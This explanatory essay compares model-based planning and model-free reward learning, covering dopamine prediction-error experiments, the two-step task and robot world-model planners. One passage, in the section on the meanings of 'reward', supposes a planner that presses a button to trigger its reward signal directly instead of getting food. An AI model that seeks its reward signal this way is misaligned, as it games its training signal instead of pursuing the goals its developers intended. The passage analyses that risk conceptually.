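# Agents that plan by simulating outcomes, compared with learning from reward signals such as dopamine

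## Learning from reward and choosing by simulation

In model-based planning, an agent (an animal, a robot, a program) predicts what each course of action would lead to, scores the predicted futures, and chooses the course of action with the best score. The usual contrast is with model-free learning, in which an agent keeps a running record of how much reward has followed each action and repeats whichever has been most rewarding, without predicting what its actions will lead to.

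Learning from reward and choosing by simulation both belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how to act well by trial and error. Psychologists and neuroscientists use the two ideas to distinguish habit from deliberate action. They also appear in arguments about what a capable artificial planner would try to get. Those arguments depend on a few definitions, and most of the confusion comes from the word "reward".

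### States, returns and values

The standard description of the problem is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state, a situation it can tell apart from others, such as a place in a maze or a position on a chessboard. It takes an action, and the environment then moves to a new state. The probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s is written P(s′ | s, a). The agent also receives a number called the reward signal. The reward function is the rule or mechanism that computes this number from what happened. "Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state.

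Single rewards are a poor guide to action, because a good move often pays nothing until much later. So the agent's target is the return, the sum of all the rewards to come, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

Murphy (2025), in the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, shows how the discount factor γ reduces the value of later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the agent has a slight incentive to reach the reward sooner. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. Discounting is equivalent to assuming a probability of 1 − γ that the process ends at each step, so a machine that acts ten times a second with γ = 0.95 plans as if its expected lifetime were about two seconds.

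The value of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect from that state onward. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. A state's value often differs from its immediate reward. For example, an empty corridor that leads to food gives no reward but has a high value. Values also depend on later behaviour, so the corridor is worth little to an agent that will turn round halfway. A value function is a learned estimate of these quantities and can be wrong.

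### Two ways to choose

A model-free agent learns its values directly from what happens to it. After each action it compares what it got with what it had expected, and moves the stored number part of the way:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ V(s′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here η is the learning rate and V(s′) is the best stored value available in the new state. The term in brackets is the reward prediction error, which is the reward received plus the value now expected, minus the value expected a moment before. Bursts of dopamine in the brain look much like this quantity. Choosing takes little computation, because the agent only looks up the stored values for its current state and takes the action with the highest one. Some model-free agents skip this comparison and store the policy itself.

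A planning agent stores something else, a world model, which is an estimate of P together with an estimate of what each outcome pays. From these it works out the value of each action at the moment of choice:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ r + γ V(s′) ], summed over every possible next state s′

To value an action, the agent takes each state the action might lead to, adds the immediate reward there to the discounted value of continuing from that state, and averages these sums, weighted by probability. It can calculate the value of continuing, V(s′), by applying the same formula from s′ and then from the states after that, which produces a tree of possible futures.

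In *Model-based reinforcement learning as cognitive search*, the neuroscientist Daw describes a tradeoff between ease of learning and ease of choosing. Model-free learning is harder because it must estimate long-run total reward from raw experience, but those estimates make choosing easy. A planner only has to learn what follows what, one step at a time, and how much reward each outcome gives, but it must then string those steps together at every decision.

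### The emptied arm

A hypothetical maze has two arms, with food worth 10 in the left arm and food worth 4 in the right. An animal has run the maze many times and always goes left. It then watches from the junction as an experimenter permanently removes the food from the left arm.

If the animal plans, the sight changes its world model so that going left now leads to an empty box. The formula gives Q(left) = 0 and Q(right) = 4, so the animal turns right on its next run, without having to visit the empty arm first. It can also plan when it is unsure what it saw. If it thinks the food has gone with probability p, left is worth 10(1 − p), which is less than 4 when p is above 0.6.

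Now suppose the animal relies on stored values, with a learning rate of 0.2. It has not gone left, so watching the experimenter produces no prediction error for the action "go left", and the stored value stays at 10. Each unrewarded visit then lowers the current value by a fifth.

| Empty visits so far | Stored value of left | Stored value of right | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | left |
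| 1 | 8 | 4 | left |
| 2 | 6.4 | 4 | left |
| 3 | 5.12 | 4 | left |
| 4 | 4.10 | 4 | left |
| 5 | 3.28 | 4 | right |

The learner makes five wasted trips before it gives up on the left arm. A longer route increases that number. If the way to the left arm has one more junction, with its own stored value, and γ stays at 1, the value of the first turn falls only after the value of the second junction has fallen. The same learner then needs ten trips to give up.

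A higher learning rate would help here, since at 0.5 the learner quits after two empty visits. But it would also make the learner overreact to chance. Suppose a different left arm holds 20 on half of all days and nothing on the rest, so that it is still worth 10 on average. A learner at 0.5 that starts from the right value will abandon this arm after two blanks in a row, which has a 1 in 4 chance of happening on its first two visits. It will then never discover its mistake unless it sometimes explores. A learner at 0.2 would abandon the arm only after five blanks in a row, which has a 1 in 32 chance of happening on its first five visits.

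A fast switch in behavior is good evidence of planning only when the change that prompts it is new to the agent. The five visits in the example depend on which situations the learner treats as different. Suppose it treats being at the junction after seeing the left arm emptied as a separate state. The first time this happens, the learner has no experience of that state to draw on. After enough such days, it will hold a low value for going left in that state and will turn right at once, without any simulation. *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* (Drummond and Niv, 2024) makes the related point that habits can be finely tuned to context. For example, someone walking home on autopilot still turns at the correct corner.

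### What each method costs

Choosing from stored values takes little computation, and in a stable world other methods rarely do better. Drummond and Niv note that these choices are optimal once learning has settled. Before the experimenter emptied the arm, the two animals behaved identically, but the one using stored values needed less computation.

Model-free learning takes a lot of trial and error, though, and the values it stores are slow to change afterwards. Drummond and Niv use the example of a blocked road. A planner that learns of the block can pick another route immediately, but a model-free learner may have no way to use the same information, because it stores only a total value for each route. If a route is worth 10, with 6 from food and 4 from water, and the water dries up, the learner can't subtract the 4 because it never stored the parts.

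Simulation is flexible but takes time and computation. With four actions available at each step, there are over a million different ten-step sequences, before allowing for chance. In small worlds, many paths pass through the same states, and Daw points out that an agent can then update every state's value in repeated sweeps. The computation required grows only in proportion to the number of states and the depth of the search. This method works for a maze, but chess has too many states for it to be practical. An agent that cuts the search short to save time gets a less accurate answer, and some decisions must be made before even a shortened search can finish.

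The planner also needs a reasonably accurate model. If the animal wrongly believes that the experimenter has refilled the left arm, planning will send it there as promptly as if the belief were true. Errors in the model's predictions grow with the number of steps, since each predicted state is the starting point for the next prediction.

In practice most systems mix the two methods, and Daw suggests that for large problems the dichotomy may be false, or at least fuzzy. An agent can plan once and store the answer for reuse, though the stored answer can become outdated, or it can simulate a few steps and then use a stored V(s′) instead of searching further. Similarly, according to Drummond and Niv, chess experts report that in the middle of a game they rarely look many moves ahead and rely on a trained sense of which positions are good, while near the end they work through all the relevant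 lines.

An agent that combines simulation with stored values can still miss a change that lies beyond its planning horizon, the number of steps it simulates. In the longer maze, for example, an animal that plans one step ahead looks only as far as the extra junction and uses the value stored there. That value is 10, so the animal goes left. It makes the same mistake as an animal acting from habit, even though it is using a world model. It is therefore often more useful to ask how far an agent simulates, and where it gets the value at the end, than whether it is a planner.

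### Three jobs for the word "reward"

By this point "reward" has done three separate jobs, and the textbook notation hides it by using the same letter for all of them.

One job of reward is to be the signal that an agent learns from. In this sense, reward is an event, a number that arrives after an action and changes what the agent has stored. In the maze, it is the 0 at the end of each empty run, which can affect only later runs.

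Reward is also what a value function predicts. The 10 stored for the left arm is a prediction of future reward signals. It was accurate for a long time, then too high for five runs.

Reward can also be the standard for scoring plans. The r in the planning formula applies to simulated situations, most of which will never happen. Whatever does this scoring can be called the evaluator. It may be a learned forecast of the reward signal, but it doesn't have to be. Murphy describes problems in which the score is 1 if a state matches a given goal and 0 otherwise, and control engineers usually write down a cost function and minimise it. An agent with this kind of evaluator could plan without ever having received a reward signal, provided it had learned its world model by observation.

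In the textbook problem, a single reward function does all these jobs, so there is no need to distinguish them. Even there, the word "reward" is used inconsistently. In one illustration, Murphy has the agent compute its rewards internally by comparing its own state with its goal, but a few pages later the formal definition has the environment send them. The mathematics works either way, but the difference matters for understanding what the agent is after. The agent might try to obtain a number sent from outside, whereas it would use an internal comparison to evaluate things.

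A change in hunger can distinguish an animal that acts on stored values from one that plans. If the animal eats its fill before the run, no new signal has arrived and the stored forecast for the left arm is still 10, so an animal that acts on stored values sets off as usual. A planner that scores predicted food by its present appetite gives both arms roughly zero and stays put. Daw reports that, after long training, rats will under some conditions keep working for food they do not currently want.

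Much of the dispute over planning agents comes from confusing the signal an agent learns from with the standard it uses to score plans. To conclude that an agent trained on reward will plan to get reward, we need an argument that training produced an evaluator that tracks the signal itself, rather than the things that usually set it off. The opposite claim, that a planner can't care about its reward signal because it cares about the world, also depends on what the evaluator tracks. It is false for any planner whose evaluator forecasts that signal.

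A last change to the maze shows how a planner's choice depends on what it uses to score futures. The left arm has food again, and a button at the junction triggers a reward signal of 20 directly, with no food. Two planners have world models that include what the button does. One scores futures by predicted reward signal, so it rates the button at 20 and the left arm at 10, and presses the button. The other scores futures by predicted food, so it rates the button at 0 and goes left. The same training history could have produced either planner. A model-free learner behaves differently from both. If its stored value for the button starts at 0, it has no learned reason to press the button until it happens to do so. After that, the value climbs at the usual rate of 0.2, through 4, 7.2 and 9.76, and overtakes the left arm's value on the fourth press.

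## Dopamine and planning in the brain

A model-free learner needs something to carry its prediction errors to wherever it stores its values. In mammals, the best candidate is dopamine, a chemical that certain nerve cells release to influence other cells. The relevant dopamine cells are in the midbrain and send fibres to the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and to the striatum, a deeper structure that helps to select actions. Short bursts from these cells closely resemble the error term in the model-free learning rule. Animals also plan, and experiments have found evidence of planning in the dopamine signal, although many writers treat dopamine as a sign of model-free learning because of this resemblance.

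### The prediction-error account

In the 1980s and 1990s, the neurophysiologist Wolfram Schultz and his coworkers recorded from dopamine cells in alert monkeys as the animals saw cues and received rewards. Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski (1996) built a mathematical theory on those recordings. A year later, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, proposed that the changing output of the cells signals errors in the prediction of future rewards. At each moment the error is

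δ = r + γ V(s′) − V(s)

This is the error from the model-free learning rule, applied to the value of a situation instead of an action. The learner adds ηδ to V(s), where η is again the learning rate. Computer scientists call this method temporal-difference learning because it compares predictions made at successive moments.

Suppose a light comes on and, after a short pause, an animal receives a drop of juice with a reward value of 1. The animal can't predict when the light will come on, so the value just before it stays at 0. The values of the light and the pause also start at 0. We set γ to 1 and η to 0.5 to keep the arithmetic simple.

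| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the pause begins | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| After long training | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Juice withheld after long training | 1 | 0 | −1 |

On the first trial the juice is completely unexpected, and the error of 1 raises the value of the pause to 0.5. On the second trial the pause is worth 0.5 but the light is still worth 0, so the start of the pause produces a positive error, which raises the value of the light. The errors in every rewarded row add up to 1, the size of the reward. Learning only moves the error earlier, until all of it occurs at the light, where it stays. If the experimenter then withholds the juice, the animal receives 0 where it expected 1, and the error is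 −1.

Real dopamine cells follow this pattern closely. *Updating dopamine reward signals* (Schultz, 2013) reports that 75–80% of them respond to unexpected food or drink, starting within a tenth of a second and lasting less than a fifth of a second. A fully predicted reward produces no response, and a disappointing one makes the cells fall quiet. Most of the cells also respond to cues that predict reward. They normally fire only three to five times a second, so a burst can triple the rate, while a pause can only lower it to zero. Pauses can still reflect negative errors of different sizes because their length varies with the size of the disappointment.

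The match is less exact for delayed rewards. A discount factor below 1 implies that the response to a cue should shrink as the wait grows, and Schultz reports this for delays of 2 to 16 seconds. But the formula also implies that it should shrink at a constant rate. The monkeys' choices implied that a reward lost 25% of its value when the delay rose from 2 to 4 seconds, 50% at 8 seconds and 75% at 16. A constant rate that gave the same loss at 4 seconds would give losses of about 58% at 8 seconds and 87% at 16.

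Recordings of dopamine cells resemble the formula for prediction error, but experiments based on a procedure called blocking give better evidence that the brain learns from this signal. In blocking, an animal first learns that a tone predicts food. The experimenter then presents the tone together with a light, followed by the same food. Because the tone already predicts the food, the error is zero and the animal learns little about the light. *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors* (Sadacca et al., 2016) describes work in which researchers controlled dopamine cells in rats with optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen cells respond to pulses of light. Very brief stimulation or inhibition at the right moment was enough to restore learning that normally depends on a positive or negative error. Dopamine can therefore act as a teaching signal, at least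 in some circuits.

### Pleasure, "wanting" and goals

The prediction-error account gives a reason to doubt the popular description of dopamine as the brain's pleasure chemical. After long training, the juice produces no dopamine response, though it presumably tastes as good as it did on the first day. Berridge and Robinson (1998) reached a similar conclusion in *What is the role of dopamine in reward* by reviewing the literature and testing which responses to reward remained once dopamine was gone. In their view, dopamine makes a reward and the cues that predict it attractive and hard to ignore, a quality they call incentive salience, but it doesn't produce the pleasure of the reward. They call the attraction "wanting" and the pleasure "liking", with quotation marks because neither has to be conscious.

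Berridge and Robinson also denied that dopamine causes animals to learn about rewards. The optogenetic experiments are evidence against that denial, but not against incentive salience, because a burst of dopamine could both change a stored value and make a cue more attractive at that moment.

Learning from δ also does not make δ the animal's goal. The learning rule strengthens actions that lead to a high total reward, and in a stable world the animal learns to predict the payoffs of these actions. An animal that sought large positive errors would do better to forget what it had learned, so that every meal came as a surprise. The reward signal corresponds to r, which is 1 on every rewarded trial in the table, even when the error at the juice has fallen to 0. An animal could still come to seek dopamine release if some evaluator in its brain forecast that release, but this would need separate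 evidence.

### When an outcome changes its worth

The standard test for planning in animals is outcome devaluation. A rat learns to press a lever for a particular food. The experimenter then makes the food less desirable while the rat is away from the lever, for example by letting it eat its fill or by making it ill after it eats the food. Afterward, the rat gets access to the lever again, but pressing it no longer produces food.

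The logic is the same as for the animal that ate its fill before running the maze. The last step must be run without food, because a model-free rat could otherwise learn from the disappointing food and slow down. A rat that presses less from the start must be combining the knowledge that the lever gives this food with the knowledge that the food is no longer worth having. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) observe in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* that results of this kind suggest animals can choose by representing likely outcomes. The overtrained rats of the previous section showed the opposite result on the same test, as they went on working for food they didn't want.

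*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) reports a more dramatic change in value. The experimenters fitted 12 rats with tubes that squirted liquid into their mouths. A metal lever slid out of the wall with a distinctive sound before each squirt of a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. A different lever and sound came before a sugar solution, and a third lever predicted nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats nibbled the sugar lever and kept away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

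Then one night the experimenters gave the rats injections that imitate the body's signals of sodium shortage, a state none of the rats had ever been in. The next day the levers appeared again without any liquid. The first time the salt lever came out, the rats approached, sniffed and gnawed it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change. Some days later, when their sodium had returned to normal, the salt lever no longer attracted them and partly repelled them again, though they hadn't tasted the strong solution since the day of the test.

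A stored value could not have produced the switch, because nothing had happened overnight to generate a prediction error and change that value. If training had left the lever with a value of −4, it would still have been −4 in the morning. The rats must have remembered that the lever led to a salty taste, and judged that taste by the state of their bodies when they saw the lever again.

Dayan and Berridge (2014) point out in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* that even this result is hard to explain with an ordinary planner. A planner that scores outcomes from memory would have given intense salt a low score, because the animal had only ever found it disgusting. The animal had learned to predict the salt, but it hadn't learned the new score, which probably came from an inborn mechanism that makes salt attractive to an animal short of sodium.

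In other experiments, rats newly hungry for salt did not perform actions that had earlier produced it until they had tasted salt in this state and found it good. Robinson and Berridge attribute the difference to the cue. They think the brain can revalue a distinctive cue directly from the body's state, whereas a choice between actions depends more on remembered value.

The rats in the lever experiment used a model to evaluate a cue, but there is no sign that they compared actions by simulating where each would lead. Nibbling the lever had never produced salt and didn't produce any during the test. Psychologists call such a reaction Pavlovian, meaning that a cue triggers it whether or not it does any good. Dayan and Berridge expect that the rats' original reactions to the levers would have persisted even if those reactions had lost them sugar or brought them more salt.

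The body's state could adjust stored values through a gain factor, κ, but the animal would still need a small world model. Multiplying by κ can't turn a negative value into a positive one, so for salt Robinson and Berridge add log κ instead. When κ is 1, the logarithm is 0 and the learned value doesn't change. When κ is 400, the logarithm is about 6, which would turn −4 into +2. The animal needs the model to record which lever predicts salt, because the adjustment must apply to that lever and not to the blank one.

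Dopamine's role is uncertain. In separate rats, seeing the salt cue while short of sodium raised a marker of nerve-cell activity to more than four times its usual level in the area that holds the dopamine cells. The marker doesn't show that dopamine caused the change in behaviour. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, the part of the striatum most often linked to reward, had no effect on salt appetite. That experiment tested the appetite itself and not attraction to a learned cue, so the two results are compatible, but it weakens the case for dopamine as the cause.

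### Separating the two strategies in people

Daw and colleagues designed a task in which planning and model-free learning lead to different choices on ordinary trials, without using hormones or spoiled food to change a reward's value. In the first step of each trial, the player picks option A or B. Option A leads to situation X on 70% of trials and to situation Y on the other 30%, and B does the reverse. In X or Y, the player picks between two more options, each with some chance of paying money. Those chances drift slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

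The informative trials are those on which the player takes a rare route. Suppose every option currently looks worth 0.4. The player picks A, lands in Y against the odds, and wins 1. With a learning rate of one third, the value of the winning option in Y rises to 0.6. A planner then works out

Q(A) = 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46

Q(B) = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54

and switches to B, because B is the better way of getting back to Y. A model-free learner that credits the win directly to its first choice raises A from 0.4 to 0.6, leaves B at 0.4, and picks A again.

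| Previous trial | Model-free learner tends to | Planner tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Common route, win | repeat its first choice | repeat its first choice |
| Common route, no win | switch | switch |
| Rare route, win | repeat its first choice | switch |
| Rare route, no win | switch | repeat its first choice |

Seventeen people played 201 trials each. A reward made them more likely to repeat their first choice overall, as model-free learning predicts. The effect of the reward also depended on how they had reached it, as planning predicts. Daw and colleagues then fitted a model that combines model-free and planned values, and the median player gave them weights of 61% and 39%. The estimated effect of reward was positive in 14 of the 17 people, and its estimated dependence on the route was in the direction planning predicts in 10. Seven people showed both effects.

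A scanner measured blood oxygen in the players' brains, a rough guide to nerve-cell activity. The ventral striatum receives much of the midbrain's dopamine, and earlier studies had found signals there that resemble prediction errors. If a separate model-free system produced these signals, they should not have reflected the 70/30 structure, even in people whose choices took it into account. Instead, the striatal signal combined errors from both kinds of prediction, and the errors from planning contributed more in people whose choices relied more on planning.

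The scanner evidence is limited because the scanner measured blood oxygen in the striatum, not dopamine release. The team also looked for the planner's pattern in activity at the start of each trial. They didn't find it across the group as a whole, though it was stronger in people who planned more. The choices don't prove planning either, because a player could produce the planner's pattern without looking ahead.

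*Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* (Doody, Van Swieten and Manohar, 2022) gives the example of someone who takes an umbrella out on a summer's day and happens to meet heavy rain. A simple learner would conclude that umbrellas are good in summer, while a learner with a model of the weather would raise the value of carrying one in winter, when rain is common. In the two-step task, a player who wins in Y could likewise raise the stored value of B straight away and simply look it up on the next trial.

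To test this, Doody and colleagues recruited 30 people and told them, truthfully, that the shapes on the first-stage options had no effect on the outcome. After each trial the players rated how likely one of the shapes was to be rewarding. In the 26 players whose data the team analysed, the ratings rose after wins, and rose more after a common route than after a rare one. So knowledge of the task's structure had affected the stored value of an irrelevant feature. The effect did not appear in people who hadn't been told the structure. Some of the 39% that Daw and colleagues assign to planning may therefore come from players using a world model after the outcome to update stored values, which they then look up when choosing, instead of using the model to plan at the moment of choice.

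### Raising dopamine with L-DOPA

Wunderlich, Smittenaar and Dolan (2012), in *Dopamine Enhances Model-Based over Model-Free Choice Behavior*, found that raising dopamine neither strengthened nor disrupted the tendency to repeat rewarded choices. If dopamine served only model-free learning, more of it should have strengthened that tendency, or perhaps disrupted it. They gave 18 healthy young men 150 mg of L-DOPA, which the brain turns into dopamine, on one day and a placebo on another, about a week apart. The order varied between men, and neither the men nor the experimenters knew which was which. About 55 minutes after each dose, the men played 201 trials of the two-step task.

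The planner's pattern grew stronger on L-DOPA (p = 0.006). In the fitted model, the weight on planned values rose in 14 of the 18 men (p = 0.005). Neither the simple effect of reward on repetition nor the learning rate changed detectably. Most of the shift came after unrewarded trials, so Wunderlich and colleagues suggest that a failure may prompt people to reconsider their options and that dopamine makes this easier. They also suggest that dopamine may improve the working memory and reasoning that planning requires.

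Wunderlich and colleagues reject the simplest model-free explanation, that extra dopamine blunted the effect of disappointments and so left planning with more influence over choices. This would have changed choices after common and rare routes alike, and would probably have made second-stage choices noisier, but they found no sign of either. They couldn't tell whether the drug had changed how the men chose or how they learned, because a model could also be used to update stored values, as in the umbrella example.

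Deserno, Moran and colleagues later tested that possibility in *Dopamine enhances model-free credit assignment through boosting of retrospective model-based inference* (2021). They gave 62 healthy people levodopa (another name for L-DOPA) and a placebo, and used a task that measures how a model guides stored values separately from forward planning. They concluded that dopamine strengthened the model's guidance of stored values. The review *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us about the Action of Antidepressants?* (2022) describes similar evidence from people with Parkinson's disease, who lack dopamine. Off their medication, they used the structure of a task less than healthy people did, and the medication removed the deficit.

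These experiments make it hard to assign dopamine to model-free learning alone, but their methods are imprecise. L-DOPA raises dopamine throughout the brain for a whole session, whereas a prediction-error burst lasts a fraction of a second. The drug might increase planning by improving working memory in the prefrontal cortex rather than through prediction errors.

### Inference inside the error signal

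Recordings from dopamine cells are more direct evidence. The formula for δ doesn't specify where its values come from. A purely model-free system would use only values learned from past rewards, but if the brain can compute better values from a world model, it could use those in the same formula.

Schultz gives several examples in which the dopamine signal seems to reflect knowledge of a task's rules. In one, the experimenters repeatedly swapped which of two positions was rewarded. Monkeys that had learned this rule changed their choices after a single trial, and their dopamine responses to both positions changed as quickly, even though they hadn't yet seen the newly correct position followed by reward. In another task, reward became more likely with each unrewarded trial. The longer the monkeys had gone without reward, the smaller the dopamine burst when it came, as expected if the animal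 knows that a reward is due. Simple learning would have produced a larger burst, because it lowers the expectation of reward after each unrewarded trial.

Many of the newer studies concern hidden states, facts about the situation that an animal can't see and must infer. Suppose a mouse knows two settings, one that always pays 1 unit of water and one that always pays 10, and it receives 4 units in an unclear setting. It may decide it is in the poor setting and expect 1 next time, so a second helping of 4 gives an error of +3. If it receives 6 instead, it may decide it is in the rich setting and expect 10, so a second helping of 6 gives an error of −4. The larger reward then produces the smaller dopamine response. *Belief state representation in the dopamine system* (2018) found this kind of reversal in mice, whose dopamine responses didn't rise steadily with reward size.

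When an animal chooses between two options, it can learn about both from either outcome if it knows that one is good whenever the other is bad. A simple model-free learner can't make this inference, so it changes the value of an option only after trying it. In *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus* (2024), such inference also strongly influenced the dopamine signals of mice.

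All these animals had long practice with their tasks, so they may have only looked like planners. As the emptied-arm example showed, a well-trained learner can do so if it has the right set of situations. Sensory preconditioning avoids this problem. An animal first experiences two neutral cues in sequence, such as a tone and then a light, with no reward. Later the light alone comes before food. When the tone is played again, the animal behaves as if food were coming, even though food has never followed the tone. Sadacca and colleagues found that dopamine cells in rats responded to the tone as well as to the light. The review *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (2017) explains that this takes a mental map of how the cues relate, because the tone itself was never paired with reward.

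*Preconditioned cues have no value* (Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum, 2017) tested a model-free explanation of preconditioning. The rat might have recalled the tone while the light was being paired with food, and the tone could have gained stored value that way. Rats will work to play a cue that has value of its own. In this test, they worked for a cue that had come directly before food, but not for the preconditioned tone. The tone predicted food without having become valuable in itself, as expected of a link in a world model.

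In *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024) measured dopamine activity in mice doing a two-step task, and also manipulated it to test whether it affected their choices. Dopamine activity followed prediction errors based on values that the mice had inferred from the structure of the task. Rewards strongly affected what the mice chose next, but switching dopamine cells on or off at the moment of the outcome didn't change later choices.

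If dopamine errors had been adjusting the value of each choice from trial to trial, artificial errors should have shifted the next choice. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues reproduced their data with a network in which a simulated cortex learned to track the hidden state of the task by predicting observations. A simulated basal ganglia (the group of structures that includes the striatum) learned values and actions from prediction errors. In that network, a reward is evidence about which side is currently good. The animal can use this evidence immediately because it has already learned what to do in each state, and dopamine may have trained those responses during the earlier weeks. So a dopamine response at the time of a reward isn't necessarily what makes the reward affect the next choice.

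### Why dopamine ramps up

In some tasks, dopamine also rises steadily as an animal approaches a familiar reward. This shouldn't happen on the simplest prediction-error account, because after long training the prediction error in the time between cue and reward falls to zero. Some researchers concluded that dopamine sometimes signals value itself, which grows as a reward gets closer.

PsyPost's *A new dual process theory solves the mystery of dopamine ramps* describes a recent proposal that keeps the prediction error. It assumes that the brain has a fast system that infers values from a world model and a slow system that stores them. The error compares a blend of the two with the stored value alone:

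δ = r + γ V_blend(s′) − V_stored(s)

The asymmetry makes sense because the prediction error corrects the stored value. The brain should therefore subtract exactly that value from its target, and the target should be the best estimate it can make.

This produces a ramp. Suppose the blend gives equal weight to both systems, the inferred values are already correct, and the stored values have reached only a fraction f of the correct value V*. On the way to the goal, before any reward arrives, the formula reduces to

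δ = ½ (1 − f) V*(s)

Because of discounting, V* grows as the goal gets closer. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 and no values stored yet, the error rises from 0.30 six steps from the reward to 0.45 two steps from it. This ramp is half as tall when the stored values are halfway to correct, and it disappears when they are fully correct, even if the animal has run straight to the goal since the first day.

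In mice running along a track, similar dopamine ramps appeared within a few runs, faded over long training and returned when the experimenters changed which end gave the larger reward. In a virtual corridor, moving a mouse suddenly towards the goal produced an extra burst of dopamine, and a longer jump produced a bigger burst. The burst depends on how much the value has just changed, which fits an error signal better than a value signal. PsyPost also reports on a corridor that grew darker as the animal advanced, where dopamine rose and then fell before the goal. The simulation produced the same rise and fall because the simulated animal became unsure where it was.

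So far the theory has mainly explained existing recordings. It also reduces the world to a shortest path to one final goal, as PsyPost points out, while a real animal keeps acting after it has eaten. A stricter test would be to silence the input from the frontal cortex to the dopamine cells, which should abolish the ramps if the theory is right. If the theory holds up, a world model helps to train the brain's stored values, so those values are not strictly model-free.

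### Other theories of dopamine

Some researchers have argued that dopamine responds to anything important, including punishment. In some experiments, 35–65% of dopamine cells responded to cues for unpleasant events such as a puff of air. Schultz replies that fewer than 15% respond to the air puff itself, which ought to matter more than a cue for it. He suspects that the cells react at first to any cue that resembles a rewarding one, before the brain has identified it. When experimenters kept the visual cue for the puff but changed the reward cue from an image to a sound, the share of cells responding to the puff cue fell from 65% to below 15%. This is good evidence that much of the response came from confusion between cues. A small group of dopamine cells still seems to respond to unpleasant events.

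Another challenge is that dopamine may carry prediction errors about more than value. *Model-based predictions for dopamine* (Langdon, Sharpe and colleagues, 2017) reviews findings which suggest that these errors reflect several features of an expected outcome. If so, dopamine could help to build a world model. Four years earlier, Schultz knew of no evidence that dopamine helps an animal acquire such a model.

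*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) describes experiments that tested whether a burst of dopamine adds value to a cue or strengthens its link to what follows. Stimulating a rat's dopamine cells helped it learn that a cue led to food, so it went to the food cup more often when the cue appeared. But the rat wouldn't work to obtain the cue, as it should have if the burst had simply added value. Another experiment used sensory preconditioning, in which rats learn that one cue precedes another, then that the second leads to food, and come to respond to the first as well. They respond less to the first cue after 48 pairings with the second than after the usual 12. If dopamine bursts add value, many bursts during the pairings should increase the response, but if they strengthen the link between the cues, the response should decline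 sooner. The paper reports that it declined sooner, with no sign of added value. This conflicts with the original theory more than the findings on inferred values do, because those changed only the predictions used to calculate the error, while here the burst itself seems to teach something other than value.

The most direct alternative to the prediction-error theory is that animals learn the causes of important events. In the ANCCR model, an animal looks back from a meaningful event, such as a reward, and learns which events reliably come before it. Dopamine helps to mark which events are worth explaining. Qian, Hennig and colleagues (2025) tested this model along with older theories based on contingency, which is the probability of reward with a cue minus the probability without it. If reward follows a cue 75% of the time and never comes otherwise, the contingency is 0.75. If the experimenter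 also gives rewards on half of the occasions without the cue, it drops to 0.25. By the traditional definition, the drop is the same whether the extra rewards come without warning or follow a second cue.

When extra rewards came without warning, mice licked less in anticipation after the original cue, and their dopamine response to it shrank. Neither changed when a second cue announced the extra rewards. Qian and colleagues conclude that the results conflict with both the traditional contingency account and ANCCR. A temporal-difference model can reproduce them because rewards that may come at any moment raise the value of waiting, which makes the original cue a smaller improvement. When a second cue announces the extra rewards, the model can attach their value to that cue instead.

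The model does this only if it divides the time between trials into suitable states. Theorists who are free to choose those states can fit a wide range of results. The case for prediction errors over causal learning therefore depends partly on independent evidence about which situations a mouse can tell apart.

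## How a planning agent turns predictions into a choice

Experiments on animals can show that a world model influenced a choice, but they rarely reveal the steps of the calculation. Artificial planners are easier to follow because engineers designed the steps and can inspect every intermediate result.

### One decision, step by step

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a planner called V-JEPA 2-AC that controls a robot arm at a table. A person gives it a photograph of the result they want, such as a cup in a new place. At each decision, a neural network called the encoder first turns the current camera image into a latent state, a long list of numbers that describes the scene. The encoder does the same for the goal photograph.

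The planner then proposes many sequences of hand movements and makes a rollout, one simulated future, for each. The world model f takes the latent state z₀ and the first movement a₀ and predicts the next latent state. It then repeats the step on its own prediction:

z₁ = f(z₀, a₀), z₂ = f(z₁, a₁), and so on up to z_H

H is the planning horizon. An evaluator scores each rollout, here by the distance between its last predicted state and the latent state of the goal photograph. The planner picks the sequence of movements with the smallest distance, and the arm carries out only the first one. The camera then takes a new image and the planner starts again.

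A similar planner in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) starts with a very simple distance, the average squared difference between two lists of 327,680 numbers. This distance gives a patch of empty table as much weight as the patch with the cup in it.

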